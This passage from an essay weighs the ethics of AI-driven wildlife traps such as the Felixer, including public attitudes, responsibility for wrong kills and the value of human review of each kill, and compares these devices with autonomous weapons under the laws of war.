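None of these figures measures support for a device that chooses its own target. *The Significance of Social Perceptions in Implementing Successful Feral Cat Management Strategies*, a 2019 review, provides the closest evidence. It describes negative reactions in the news and on social media to the use of 1080 in baits and grooming traps. People objected to how long the poison takes to kill and to the animals' apparent discomfort, and they feared for their pets. Social media posts do not show how common these views are. The objections to a slow death would still apply if the classifier were perfect or a person approved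 every firing, so a faster-acting poison might address these objections better than more accurate software.

### What animal welfare and conservation groups want

The RSPCA, Australia's best-known animal welfare charity, does not oppose all killing of feral cats. In its *Submission to the inquiry into feral and domestic cats in Australia* (2020), it accepts that people sometimes need to manage wild animals, but argues that the methods must be humane because calling an animal a pest does not reduce its capacity to suffer. In *Feral cat plan targets the wrong cats*, the charity welcomes investment in new technology but objects to the Australian government's inclusion of domestic cats in its feral cat plan. It wants a separate plan for domestic cats, including those without owners.

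Welcoming research into new technology does not mean endorsing the Felixer. The RSPCA's main objection to the plan is about which cats count as targets, and a better cat detector would not resolve that objection.

Some groups reject the device outright. 600 Million Dogs' petition *Australia's cat killing machine* calls on the government to drop the Felixer and invest in birth control for cats. It reports that Felixers killed two-thirds of the feral cats on "a remote island" in six weeks, but the figures appear to come from the fenced-paddock trial in South Australia. Its claim that the poison causes a slow death is better supported, since poisoned cats take hours to die.

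Conservation groups tend to compare the Felixer, a grooming trap, with other ways of killing cats. *Feral cats*, by FAME, a charity that funds work on endangered Australian species, presents grooming traps as highly targeted and humane. FAME also expects Felixers to keep working however many cats or prey animals there are, because the cats do not have to change their behaviour. This was too optimistic, as some cats in later trials avoided the devices.

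PestSmart information from 2020 lists two Indigenous ranger groups among the organisations that had conducted or supported Felixer trials, along with government bodies, environmental charities and mining companies. Taking part in a trial does not necessarily mean that a group or its community approves of using the device permanently.

Nathan reviewed published work and tribal management plans from New Zealand for evidence of Māori attitudes to cats. Most Māori appear to regard feral cats as pests and generally support controlling or eradicating them, with some reservations about the methods.

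### New Zealand adds feral cats to its targets

In November 2025, New Zealand's conservation minister, Tama Potaka, announced that feral cats, which he called "stone cold killers", would join the Predator Free 2050 target list. Listing them allows national coordination and makes it easier for projects to get funding. Kinship reports that one feral cat killed more than 100 endangered short-tailed bats in a week in 2010, and that feral cats killed 20% of the kea that researchers monitored in Arthur's Pass between 2019 and 2021.

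Potaka cited a consultation in which over 90% of participants backed "improved feral cat management". Participants chose whether to respond, so they may not represent New Zealanders as a whole, and someone who wants feral cats sterilised could also support better management. The result therefore does not show that 90% of New Zealanders support killing cats, let alone killing them with a machine. In the 2017 survey, 85% wanted action, but 39% chose lethal methods.

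Anne Batley, who founded the New Zealand Cat Foundation, disputes estimates of how many birds cats kill. She also objects to camera-operated poison sprays, which she says make cats tear at their bodies and die slowly. She is right that death from the Felixer's gel can be slow, but the gel does not work by making cats tear at their skin.

OIPA's *New Zealand Predator Free 2050* (2026), a briefing by an international animal protection organisation and its partners, criticises the programme's reliance on trapping, poisoning and shooting, including by community groups. It argues that the government has paid too little attention to non-lethal alternatives.

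Rachel Kirkman of the Department of Conservation says that pet cats are not targets, but a trap set to kill cats would still need a way to distinguish pets from other cats. New Zealand has no national law on managing pet cats. A proposed law would require owners to microchip, sterilise and register their cats, which would make a trap that detects microchips much more useful.

The Otago Daily Times reported in July 2026 that hunters in a North Canterbury competition had killed a record 441 cats entered as feral. The organiser, Matt Bailey, said that people had scanned all the bodies and found no microchips. This is decent evidence that few of the cats were microchipped pets, but it can't rule out pets without chips, and a scan after death is too late to save a pet.

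### Living beside an eradication programme

An eradication programme is trying to remove every feral cat from Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, where people farm and keep pets. The programme uses Felixers on the Dudley Peninsula, a mixture of farmland and bush.

Residents might have to live with the cull for years. Wayne and colleagues cite a population model in which killing at least 60% of the cats at first, and then at least half of those remaining each year, would reduce the population to 1% of its original size within ten years. With an average of 0.37 feral cats per square kilometre and an area of about 4,400 square kilometres, the island would have about 1,600 cats at the start and 16 at the end. Those 16 could breed, and so could an unsterilised pet that joined them, so eradicating feral cats also depends on owners sterilising their pets or keeping them from straying.

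The programme also depends on landholders, because anyone who wants to put a Felixer on private land needs their permission. A few refusals could leave places where cats survive, even if most residents support the programme. Sheep farmers have a reason to agree, since cats spread diseases that cost them money. But they also have reason to be careful about where the devices are placed, because trials on the island found that Felixers can mistake lambs for targets, as they did around Dryandra.

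Deak (2020) surveyed landholders on Kangaroo Island and near the Grampians in Victoria about which cat control methods they would accept on their properties. The survey found that gender, land use and previous knowledge of the methods were factors in their attitudes. A single figure for "community support" is therefore less useful than asking the people whose land the programme needs.

People also live on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Felixers have helped remove more than 1,100 cats there since 2022, according to Animal Friendly Life's *RSPCA’s concerns with government’s plans to manage feral cats in Australia*. This total cannot show whether any of the cats were pets.

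### Theft and tampering

Zeehan's council had to pause its cat trapping after people tampered with traps and stole them, some with cats inside. Thieves in New Zealand ripped predator traps from the trees and bases that volunteers had bolted them to, according to the Department of Conservation's *Conservationists shocked at theft of predator traps at Okura Bush*. It was the second theft on the same stretch of track.

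Neither theft proves that the public opposes trapping. Thieves may want the equipment or the cats, or may object to the killing. After thefts and vandalism near Queenstown, a spokesman for a local trapping group told the Otago Daily Times (*Big setback pest traps stolen and vandalised*) that someone might be against trapping, but nobody really knew.

These incidents involved ordinary traps, which contain no poison. A stolen Felixer might hold ten cartridges, each with more than enough 1080 to kill a dog. The device photographs whatever crosses its sensors. This may deter some thieves, but the photographs will not help if the camera is stolen too.

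Protecting equipment from theft can conflict with protecting pets. Zeehan's council does not announce where it will put its cage traps, because people have stolen them before. This secrecy is reasonable for cages, since staff can release any pet they catch. Anyone using a Felixer has to tell the neighbours beforehand, because a warning after it has fired may come too late to save their pets.

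## May a machine decide to kill an animal without a person in the loop?

Devices that kill or catch animals differ in who identifies the animal, who fires, and whether anyone can still prevent that particular death.

| Device | Who identifies the animal | Who fires | Who can stop that kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousetrap or box trap | Nobody | The animal sets it off | Nobody |
| Poison bait | Nobody | The animal eats it | Nobody |
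| AT520-AI trap | Program | The animal, once the program has armed the trap | Nobody |
| Multi-trap, armed Felixer | Program | Program | Nobody |
| Photonic Fence | Program | Program | Nobody, in practice |
| COTSbot on a cable | Program, then a person | Robot, after approval | The person watching |
| Intelli-cam pig trap | Program counts the pigs | Program shuts the gate, a person shoots | The person who comes to shoot |
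| Pig trap with a phone link | Person | Person | The same person |
| Lionfish robot | Person | Person | The same person |

Suppose a community has good reasons to kill every stoat on an island and has decided to do it. What changes morally when a program picks out each stoat? Whether anyone should kill stoats is a separate question, because an objection to killing them would apply equally to a trapper with a rifle.

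The best-known principles for pest control are the seven in *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control* (Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues, 2017), which a panel of 20 experts developed at a two-day workshop. They concern the programme as a whole, and none addresses whether a person has to choose each animal. Control should begin, where possible, with changes to the human practices that cause the conflict. It should rest on evidence of significant harm, have measurable aims and harm as few animals as possible. It should also reflect community values, belong to a long-term plan and respond to the specific situation rather than to a label such as "pest".

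Work on AI ethics has rarely covered animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, reviewed 72 sets of AI principles and found that only one, from the Serbian government, discussed animals.

### Fewer wrong kills

The most practical argument for automation has three premises.

1. The programme will kill its targets by one method or another.
2. Among the methods that work, managers should choose the one that does the least harm to other animals.
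3. A device that recognises its targets harms fewer other animals than baits or box traps do.

It follows that managers should use the device.

Whether the third premise is true depends on the place. It holds in the jarrah forest, where leghold traps caught native animals far more often than they caught cats, and the Felixer in conservative mode did not fire at any native animals. It may well be false where Tasmanian devils live. The premise also compares the device only with baits and box traps. Someone who checks a cage trap every morning can release whatever is in it, so a device can be better than baits but worse than cage traps.

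The second premise assumes the method should be chosen by counting harm, which some moral theories reject. *Just War and Robots' Killings* describes the same argument for military robots, that fewer deaths would justify using them, and notes that just war theory does not treat total welfare as decisive. This reservation carries less weight in pest control, because anyone who accepts the programme already accepts killing cats so that more bilbies can live. It would be odd to count harm when deciding to kill the cats but not when choosing the trap.

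Coghlan and Parker (2024), in *Helping and not Harming Animals with AI*, argue that companies and organisations normally have a duty to make sure their AI does not harm animals, even if they have no specific duty to benefit them. That duty seems to count against building a machine that kills, although a manager whose box traps already kill weka would do less harm with a more selective trap. If a company that has never made traps builds one, it will be responsible for killing weka that it would otherwise have left alone. But Coghlan and Parker also count it as a kind of harm when people fail to build systems that would spare animals from existing human activities, so the company cannot assume that doing nothing is harmless.

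### The mousetrap argument

Defenders of automation can argue that a mousetrap kills without any decision about the individual mouse, and that many people who dislike the idea of a killing machine have set one.

1. In a justified programme, people may set a mousetrap, although nobody judges the mouse that dies in it.
2. A trap with a species classifier is a mousetrap with an extra check before it fires.
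3. An extra check can only prevent killings, and preventing some killings cannot make a permissible practice wrong.
4. People may therefore set a trap with a classifier.

This works for a device that is just an ordinary trap with a lock added, and the AT220-AI is close to that. In the same place and during the same hours, it should kill only animals that the plain AT220 could have killed, and it should spare some that the plain AT220 would kill, such as kākā.

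The second premise is false for devices that change more than that. The Multi-trap has no box, so it can kill stoats that would never have entered one. But a box also keeps birds out, so their safety now depends on the program. The Felixer is even less like a mousetrap, since it shoots cats that are walking past.

Recognition also changes where people are willing to put a trap. According to Predator Free NZ, the team on Waiheke wanted traps it could place anywhere, because much of the island is private land where people have pets. Suppose a classifier makes a trap ten times less likely to kill a visiting non-target, and the owner then moves the trap to a place where non-targets visit 20 times as often. The trap will kill twice as many non-targets as before.

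The first premise is also open to question, since some people think mousetraps are wrong. Others may accept them because the person who sets one has made a general decision to kill any mouse that comes to that part of the kitchen. That seems right, and it supports the case for automation. A ranger who arms a Felixer has likewise decided to kill any cat that uses the track, and the program applies a rule that people wrote. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that a machine can have some technical autonomy without raising any issue of responsibility.

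However, the comparison with mousetraps fails when the device replaces a shooter or a cage trapper. Both look at the animal before killing it, and the comparison does not show that their judgement was worthless.

### Is anyone answerable for the death?

One objection to letting a machine decide to kill an animal is that there may be no one to hold responsible when it kills the wrong one. Suppose a Felixer kills a young bilby while the ranger who armed it is asleep. The programmer has never heard of the reserve, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible.

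1. Somebody ought to be answerable for every wrong kill.
2. People can answer only for killings that they decided on.
3. When a program picks the animal, no person has decided on that killing.
4. Letting a program choose therefore leads to deaths for which nobody can answer, which is wrong.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* credits the philosopher Robert Sparrow with the fullest version of this objection, which concerns robots in war.

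The second premise is too strong. A farmer who leaves a gate open is responsible for the sheep on the road, even without having made a decision about any sheep. People are responsible for risks they knowingly create. A ranger who arms a Felixer after months of photo-only results knows roughly how often it makes mistakes and with which species.

A person can also be answerable for a mistake without being to blame for it. If the ranger tested the device, levelled the ground and chose the cautious mode, and the device then made a mistake that happens once in a thousand passes, it would be unfair to blame the ranger. The ranger can still owe people an explanation and have to move the device or switch it off. Because the bilby cannot ask for an explanation, someone has to arrange in advance who will give one and to whom.

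A more realistic danger is that several people each have a small share of the responsibility and each points to the others. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) raise this problem in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, whose examples include COTSbot. They consider it unfair to hold users responsible for a development process in which they had no part, and note that on some views it is equally unfair to hold designers responsible for what users later do. But they see a closer link between designers and users when a robot is built for a particular ecological task, and they advise them to work together. They deliberately raise such questions without using an ethical theory to settle them.

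Responsibility for a device like the Felixer could be divided by role. Whoever approves the programme would be responsible for the choice of species and place, whoever arms the device for the risks found during the photo-only period, and the manufacturer for the effects of its software upgrades. One named person should also have the job of investigating each wrong kill. The objection applies in full to any programme that has no such person.

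People on the spot do not always take responsibility, even when they make the decisions themselves rather than leaving them to a program. *Killing Kindly* (Kung, 2026) describes fieldwork with people who kill introduced animals in New Zealand. The owner of a private sanctuary told Kung that it didn't matter when traps accidentally killed rabbits or blackbirds, because they weren't native. A former volunteer there said that a magpie had been left for days without food or water in an unchecked live-capture trap before someone shot it.

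### Attention to the individual animal

Another objection is that killing is serious enough that the killer owes the animal some attention. A program can classify animals but cannot attend to one in the relevant sense, so every animal it kills dies without the attention someone owed it.

An essay in Ars Notoria (2025) compares an ordinary slaughterhouse with one where a robot does the killing. The writer finds the robot more repulsive and wants a person to kill the pig, so that someone bears a degree of moral responsibility. Many people probably share that feeling. But the essay also describes the robot as efficient, so the difference may matter much less to the pig than to the writer.

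Kung's trappers show what attention can look like. One, whom she calls Simon, says a small prayer whenever he has to kill a live animal, hoping it will come back as a native species. He hasn't told his colleagues. Another, Ned, adopted the kittens of a cat that had died in a trap and befriended a possum that had survived the traps on his land. Kung thinks such unease is valuable because it keeps killing from becoming an unquestioned routine.

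But Simon prays for animals that are still alive when he reaches them. Kill traps usually kill when nobody is there, so most trapped stoats already die without anyone's attention, and a classifier deprives them of little. Human attention can also be unkind. Volunteers at the sanctuary threw rocks at possums in trees and swapped cruel jokes, and a "Kill Book" in the lunchroom recorded how many animals were trapped each day. Kung's account covers only three sites and mostly New Zealanders of European descent, so it is weak evidence of how common either attitude is.

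People can also pay attention to an animal after a device kills it. The Felixer photographs each cat before it fires, so a ranger who reviews the pictures sees the living animal that the device then poisoned. Someone who scatters baits may never see the animals that eat them. An automated device can therefore make people more aware of the animals they kill than baiting does, if they look at the pictures.

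People who run automated traps may stop looking at the animals killed over time. Mazhary's *Distancing animal death* reviews research on how physical distance and the words people use conceal animals' deaths and make it easier to treat animals as killable. Coghlan and Parker suggest, as a possibility rather than a finding, that AI or robot "caretakers" might estrange people from animals and make them care less. A trap that sends a daily summary reading "three rats, one possum" could plausibly have this effect. A programme could require someone to open every picture before the trap rearms, which would make somebody look even though it would not make them care.

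### Does easy killing lead to more killing?

According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the main objections to autonomous weapons is that they make wars or killings more likely. The equivalent argument about animals is that people kill more when killing takes less money and effort. Automated devices reduce both, and some of the extra killing will have no good justification.

The programme's purpose is to kill more targets, and killing them faster can mean fewer deaths in the long run. Suppose an island has 100 stoats, trappers kill 60 a year, and the survivors' young replace them. After 20 years, 1,200 stoats have died and the birds still live with stoats. If a better trap kills all 100, plus another 100 born during the campaign, only 200 die. But this works only if new stoats cannot reach the island. In open country, where Felixers seem to hold cat numbers down only while they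 stay in place, the killing may just continue.

An automated killing programme may also be hard to stop. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser ask whether an ecosystem could come to depend on a robot, and whether the robot's users would then have to keep it running indefinitely. Bilbies that multiplied under the protection of Felixers would depend on them in this way. If the money ran out after five years, the cats would return to a larger population of bilbies that had never had to avoid them. A low purchase price makes it easy to start a programme without thinking about who will pay for it in 20 years.

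Software also makes it easy to add targets. A Multi-trap user selects the target species, so adding another that the program already recognises may take only a change of settings, where it might once have taken a different trap. The principles that Dubois and colleagues report require evidence of significant harm to justify control, and each new target species should meet that standard. Somebody other than the trapper should therefore approve changes to the list of target species.

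Drones could spread the killing further than traps because they can search for animals. A trap kills only animals that come to it, which limits how many it can kill. Singer and Tse, writing in Noema magazine, include drones that target animals among the ways AI is beginning to affect animals directly.

The premise about effort is only partly true so far. Felixers cost about as much per cat as a professional shooter, and they need months of preparation at each new site. A national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm." Labour therefore still limits how widely people use Felixers. It limits the AT520-AI less, because the trap can replace helicopter trips up a mountain.

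### The nursing mother and the cat with a bandage

One objection is that some members of the target species should be spared, or at least not killed yet, for reasons that can't be known from the species alone. A device that fires at cats will fire at a mother whose kittens are waiting in a hollow log, and at a cat whose bandaged leg shows that it has an owner. A person might notice and hold fire.

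How much this matters depends on what the person can see. A trapper kneeling beside a cage may notice that a cat is nursing and so has kittens. Someone looking at a small infrared picture of her flank can spot a bandage but probably won't see that she is nursing. A shooter at night from a distance probably won't see it either.

It also depends on what the person would do. In a programme that aims to kill every cat, the mother and her kittens are all targets. Noticing her could lead someone to look for the den, so that the kittens die quickly or go to a home like Ned's instead of starving, though she would still be killed. A reviewer who spots her in the photographs the next morning can still start that search, but is less likely to find the den than someone who had followed her home.

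Some exceptions are predictable enough to put in a rule. Where dingoes are protected, Felixer users may not arm the device during dingo whelping season. A similar closed season for cats could spare litters, but it would leave more cats alive to hunt for part of the year. Such a rule also protects mothers that people deciding case by case would not have noticed.

A rule cannot cover a case that nobody thought of. A developer can train the program to recognise bandages once someone raises the problem, but there will always be another case that nobody anticipated. None of the replies removes this objection. It matters most near farms and towns, where a cat may belong to somebody, and much less inside a fenced reserve, where no pet should be.

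### What does a human check add?

Whether putting a person in the loop answers these objections depends on what that person can do. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which examines attitudes to military AI in nine countries, sets out a useful standard. The person must know how the system is behaving, monitor it as it works, be able to intervene, and be accountable for the result. Someone watching a pig trap by phone can meet all four conditions as long as the signal holds. A ranger who looks through a Felixer's photographs afterwards can understand the system and take responsibility for it, but cannot prevent the firings they show.

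People are good but not perfect at identifying animals in photographs. Snapshot Serengeti shows each camera-trap picture to many volunteers, and their combined answers have matched those of experts about 97% of the time. A single volunteer is less accurate than the group, and a trapper checking pictures alone on a phone has no group to correct mistakes. Even a careful person can rarely tell from a photograph whether a cat is feral or a pet, so someone approving each kill would often be guessing about the animals that worry the public most.

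Checking the images also takes time. The 80 traps at Motupohue produced about 2,500 images in five days. At ten seconds an image, checking them would take nearly an hour and a half a day, and few volunteers would keep that up for long.

Reviewers are less reliable when they are tired and when mistakes are rare. People searching for something in pictures miss it more often when it hardly ever appears. In the desert Felixer trial, about one firing in 28 was at a non-target. If a better program made one mistake in 500 firings, a reviewer who had approved hundreds of cats in a row might also approve firing at a bilby.

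Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, also weakens human review. A reviewer who sees a blurred brown animal labelled "stoat, 96%" is likely to judge it a stoat, and so tends to repeat the program's errors instead of catching them.

Whether a check is worth having can be worked out with the same quantities that set the confidence threshold. Let *P* be the program's precision, *c* the share of its mistakes that the reviewer catches, and *r* the share of correct identifications that the reviewer wrongly rejects. As before, *B* is the benefit of killing a target and *L* the loss from killing a non-target. Ignoring the cost of the reviewer's time, the check does more good than harm if

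(1 − *P*) × *c* × *L* > *P* × *r* × *B*.

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 2% of the targets. At the desert Felixers' precision of 96.4%, every 1,000 proposed kills include 36 mistakes. The reviewer saves 18 non-targets and lets about 19 targets go, so the check is worthwhile if a wrong kill is even slightly worse than a missed target. At 99.8% precision, roughly the share of predators among animals caught in New Zealand's ordinary traps, the reviewer saves one non-target and lets about 20 targets go. The check is then worthwhile only if a wrong kill is at least 20 times as bad as a missed target, which is plausible for a kea but perhaps not for a blackbird.

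A programme can measure *c* instead of assuming it. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons, and a trapping programme could add pictures already confirmed to show protected birds to the review queue. A reviewer who approves three of 30 such test pictures is catching about 90% of them. Hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has given one should also reduce automation bias.

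### Approving each kill or approving the rule

Some devices kill so rarely that one person with a phone could approve every kill. The desert Felixers, for example, fired 304 times in 30 months, or about once every three days. But the device would have to hold the animal while the person decided, and confinement frightens a wild cat or stoat. On an island with no native animal that resembles a stoat, a quick death in an automatic trap may be kinder than hours in a cage until somebody wakes up and approves the kill.

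The alternative is for a person to approve the place and the threshold, and then review every photograph.

| | Approve each kill | Approve the place and threshold, then review every photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A single mistake | The person may prevent it | The animal dies |
| A mistake that keeps happening | The person may miss it more than once | The person can end it after the first review |
| An unusual animal | The person may spare it | Only a rule made in advance can spare it |
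| The target animal | Waits in a cage or pen | Can die without waiting |
| No mobile signal | Killing stops | Killing continues without review |

Reviewing photographs works well against mistakes that repeat. Suppose a fault makes a trap kill a songbird every second night on average. One bird dies if someone checks the photographs each morning and switches off the trap after the first mistake, but about 15 die if someone checks only once a month. If a device makes only one mistake a year, daily review saves no more animals than monthly review, because the animal is already dead and the next mistake is a year away.

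Someone has to review the photographs, though, and a busy team may put it off. To prevent this, the trap could lock itself if nobody has opened them for, say, three days. Trappers would lose some catches during holidays, but a trap could no longer kill all winter without anyone checking what it had killed.

A person could also approve the killing of a particular animal before it next passes the device. Reardon-Smith notes that conservation projects already use AI to recognise individual animals. A Felixer in photo-only mode could photograph a striped tabby over several nights while a ranger checked that no neighbour owned it. The ranger could then authorise the device to fire at only that cat. A person would decide each death without having to do so in a fraction of a second. This approach would fail with black cats, which researchers in the jarrah forest could not tell apart, and every new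 cat could hunt until someone approved its death. It might suit the edge of a town better than a reserve where one cat can kill dozens of bilbies.

Where a device could mistakenly kill someone's pet or a threatened animal that resembles the target, it seems worth the delay to hold the animal until a person has looked at it. Where neither mistake is likely, letting the device kill under a well-chosen rule, with prompt review, loses little and may spare the targets some suffering.

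### Does it matter if the animal may feel nothing?

Coghlan and Parker's framework covers sentient animals, meaning those that can have experiences such as pain. Cats, stoats and pigs clearly qualify, and the evidence for fish is good. It is harder to tell whether insects and starfish are sentient.

Insects have brains, and some of their behaviour is difficult to explain as reflex. In experiments, bumblebees put up with uncomfortable heat to reach a sweeter sugar solution. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, issued by a group of scientists and philosophers in 2024, recognises a realistic possibility that insects are conscious, but it doesn't name starfish. A starfish has no brain, only a ring of nerves around its mouth and a cord along each arm, so the case that it is conscious is much weaker.

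A small chance that an animal is sentient can still matter when a device kills many of them. If there is a 10% chance that mosquitoes are sentient, and a sentient mosquito's death matters a thousandth as much as a cat's, then each mosquito counts for one ten-thousandth of a cat. A laser that kills one or two mosquitoes a second would do as much expected harm as killing a cat every 1.4 to 2.8 hours. Both the 10% and the thousandth are guesses, and making each ten times smaller makes the estimated harm 100 times smaller. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to settle whether to use the laser, and stopping malaria could outweigh the deaths of a great many mosquitoes on any of these figures.

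Doubt about whether mosquitoes are sentient is a weak reason to require a person to approve each laser shot. Nobody who sprays insecticide considers each mosquito either, and a person could not approve shots as fast as the laser can fire them. The doubt is a stronger reason to set the laser to kill mosquitoes at once instead of leaving them disabled for hours.

Doubt about whether insects suffer also strengthens the case for accuracy. Killing a malaria mosquito may save a person from illness, which easily outweighs a small chance that it suffers, but killing a harmless midge by mistake has no benefit to justify even a small chance of suffering.

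A person can easily approve each starfish killing, because starfish move slowly enough for someone to check the pictures overnight. But the moral reason to require approval is weak, because starfish probably feel little or nothing. The objections about attention and unusual individuals are also much weaker here, since it is hard to say what anybody would owe a particular starfish.

A bad decision could still harm the reef. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser ask whether using such robots amounts to tampering with nature and how people could justify it. These questions do not depend on whether starfish feel pain. Because the starfish are native and do little damage at low density, a cull should stop well before it kills them all. Even a perfect classifier cannot distinguish, from a single picture, a starfish in an outbreak from the only one on the hectare. People therefore have to decide how many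 starfish should remain and program the robot to count them.

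## How far does the comparison with autonomous weapons hold?

Most of the debate about automated killing decisions concerns weapons. Some of its arguments apply almost unchanged to a Felixer, but others depend on facts about war or claims about human beings that have no equivalent when the target is a cat.

### Is a Felixer an autonomous weapon?

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it but doesn't have to approve its targets.

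The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, writes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or precisely where or when. The weapon's sensors and software compare whatever they detect with a "target profile", a general description of what to attack.

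An armed Felixer works as both definitions describe. A ranger activates it by switching it out of photo-only mode. Its target profile is its rules about height, legs and pace or, in newer models, the classifier. The device then selects a cat and fires without further human action. Because the device doesn't move, the ranger knows where the gel will land, but not which cat it will hit or on which night.

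The chair of the government experts who negotiated a United Nations text on these weapons in 2026 explained, according to an automatic UN transcript, that people count as choosing a group of targets, such as a particular formation, only if they identified that group themselves. If they name a category and the system picks targets within it, the system is autonomous. A Felixer set to fire at cats would be autonomous by this test, because "cats" is a category. A Felixer that a ranger had authorised to fire only at one known tabby would not, because the ranger would have picked the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Department of Defense's distinction depends on who selects the target, so the department would call this second Felixer semi-autonomous.

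Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine take over from the pilot for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If the pilot has already chosen the target, such a drone is less autonomous than a Felixer.

The Felixer is still not legally a weapon, because the American directive covers only the department's own weapons and the laws of war apply only in armed conflict.

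### Recognising a species and recognising a combatant

A cat's species never changes, and an ecologist can usually confirm it from a photograph. Developers can therefore train a classifier on thousands of correctly labelled pictures.

Being a combatant is a legal status that depends partly on conduct. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight gain protection from attack. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Two pictures of the same man in the same clothes, taken ten minutes apart, might need different labels, and the pictures may not show why.

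The closest equivalent in pest control to telling fighters from civilians is telling feral cats from pets. A Felixer can't do this, so on the edge of a town it has much the same problem as a weapon used where fighters and civilians are mixed.

Some military targets are more like species, in that they can be identified by what they are. A tank is a military objective wherever it stands, whereas a farmhouse becomes one only because of how an army uses it or plans to use it. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objectives that are military by nature. Detecting tanks is roughly the same task for a program as detecting cats, and in both cases it may encounter similar-looking objects or animals.

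A weapon, like a trap, is less precise when its targets are rare. Suppose a weapon fires at 90% of the fighters who pass it and at only one civilian in 1,000. On a street where 500 civilians pass for every fighter, it will fire at an average of 0.5 civilians for every 0.9 fighters, so more than a third of the people it fires at will be civilians.

### Opponents who try to fool the machine

Some cats learn to avoid Felixers, which usually means that a cat survives, but cats don't deliberately imitate protected species such as bilbies. An enemy army can study a weapon and deceive it, for example by hiding guns in civilian lorries or building decoys. Some fighters may disguise themselves as medics, although the laws of war forbid it. If the weapon's developers respond by loosening its target profile, the weapon may start to attack real medics.

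An error rate from a wildlife trial remains a fair guide as long as the site, the software and the local animals stay much the same. An error rate from a weapons test can go out of date much sooner, because it was measured before the enemy had responded to the weapon, and a trick that works against the weapon can spread through an army in a day.

A soldier may surrender at any moment, and an autonomous weapon would have to recognise it at once. Wildlife control devices don't need this ability because animals don't surrender. A pest programme may spare mothers during a closed season, but it can set those dates in advance.

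### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Three rules of the laws of war govern attacks, and each has a rough equivalent in the rules for wildlife devices.

| Rule | What it requires in war | Closest equivalent for wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Fire only at the target species |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Do not arm a device that misidentifies too many non-targets |
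| Precaution | Take feasible steps to verify targets, warn civilians and limit harm to them | Photo-only periods, signs and notices to neighbours |

The Australian limit of 0.5% on misidentified non-targets works more like a proportionality judgment fixed in advance than like the rule of distinction it may resemble. It allows a few wrong firings in order to kill cats, and it allows the same share everywhere.

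A fixed limit would not work in war, because the acceptable harm depends on the attack. It may be lawful to destroy a tank in an empty field but unlawful to destroy the same tank beside a full school. Both *L* and *B* in the formula for the confidence threshold would change from one attack to the next, and someone would have to judge them each time. In a reserve, they change slowly enough for a manager to review them once a season.

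The laws of war forbid an army to target one civilian deliberately, even to save ten others. Wildlife rules mostly protect populations rather than individual animals, so a manager may reasonably accept the death of one bilby to save dozens.

### Landmines and unselective traps

A snap trap resembles an anti-personnel landmine because the victim sets it off and nothing checks who the victim is. The M-44, the buried tube that sprayed cyanide at a boy and his dog in Idaho, resembles a landmine even more closely.

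The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them. It doesn't prohibit similar devices that a soldier detonates on command, the way a person closes the gate of a pig trap by phone. Whether the treaty bans a device can therefore depend on whether a person decides to detonate it, even when the explosive is the same.

Landmines cause much of their harm after the fighting ends, when no one is looking after them. Some countries that haven't joined the ban on anti-personnel mines are still bound by an older agreement, which limits how long such mines can stay active if they are scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A computer-controlled trap could easily have a similar safeguard that locked it after 30 days unless someone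 renewed its permission to kill.

According to the mousetrap argument, adding a check to a permissible trap cannot make it wrong. The argument fails for landmines if laying a basic mine is already wrong, as supporters of the mine ban treaty believe. But some European countries have recently left the treaty because of Russian threats, according to Al-Monitor (2026). If a country is going to lay mines anyway, a mine that reliably spares children is better than one that doesn't. The ICRC's proposed ban would still prohibit such a mine if it selected people as targets.

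### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the responsibility objection to autonomous weapons in 2007. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. To fight a war justly, people must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the system's limits and could not predict what it would choose.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the commander did not control which targets it would choose.
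4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to fully control but is too young to be fully responsible.

The argument carries over to animals if someone must also answer for wrongly killing one, which is plausible. But it depends heavily on the machine being unpredictable. A ranger has months of results from running the device in photo-only mode, while a commander who sends a weapon into an unfamiliar city may have nothing comparable, so the argument is stronger against the weapon.

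The gap in responsibility is wider in war because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A commander who honestly expected a weapon to spare civilians may have committed no crime when it kills them. Wildlife authorities can avoid this problem by fining the operator or requiring a report for every wrong kill, regardless of intent.

A March 2026 draft of the UN text states that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, a statement the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed in *Box V* (2026). This rules out blaming the machine but doesn't settle which person should be held responsible. An army at least has a chain of command, whereas a Felixer's maker, the ranger and the agency that approved the programme may have no common superior.

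### Does the dignity argument cover animals?

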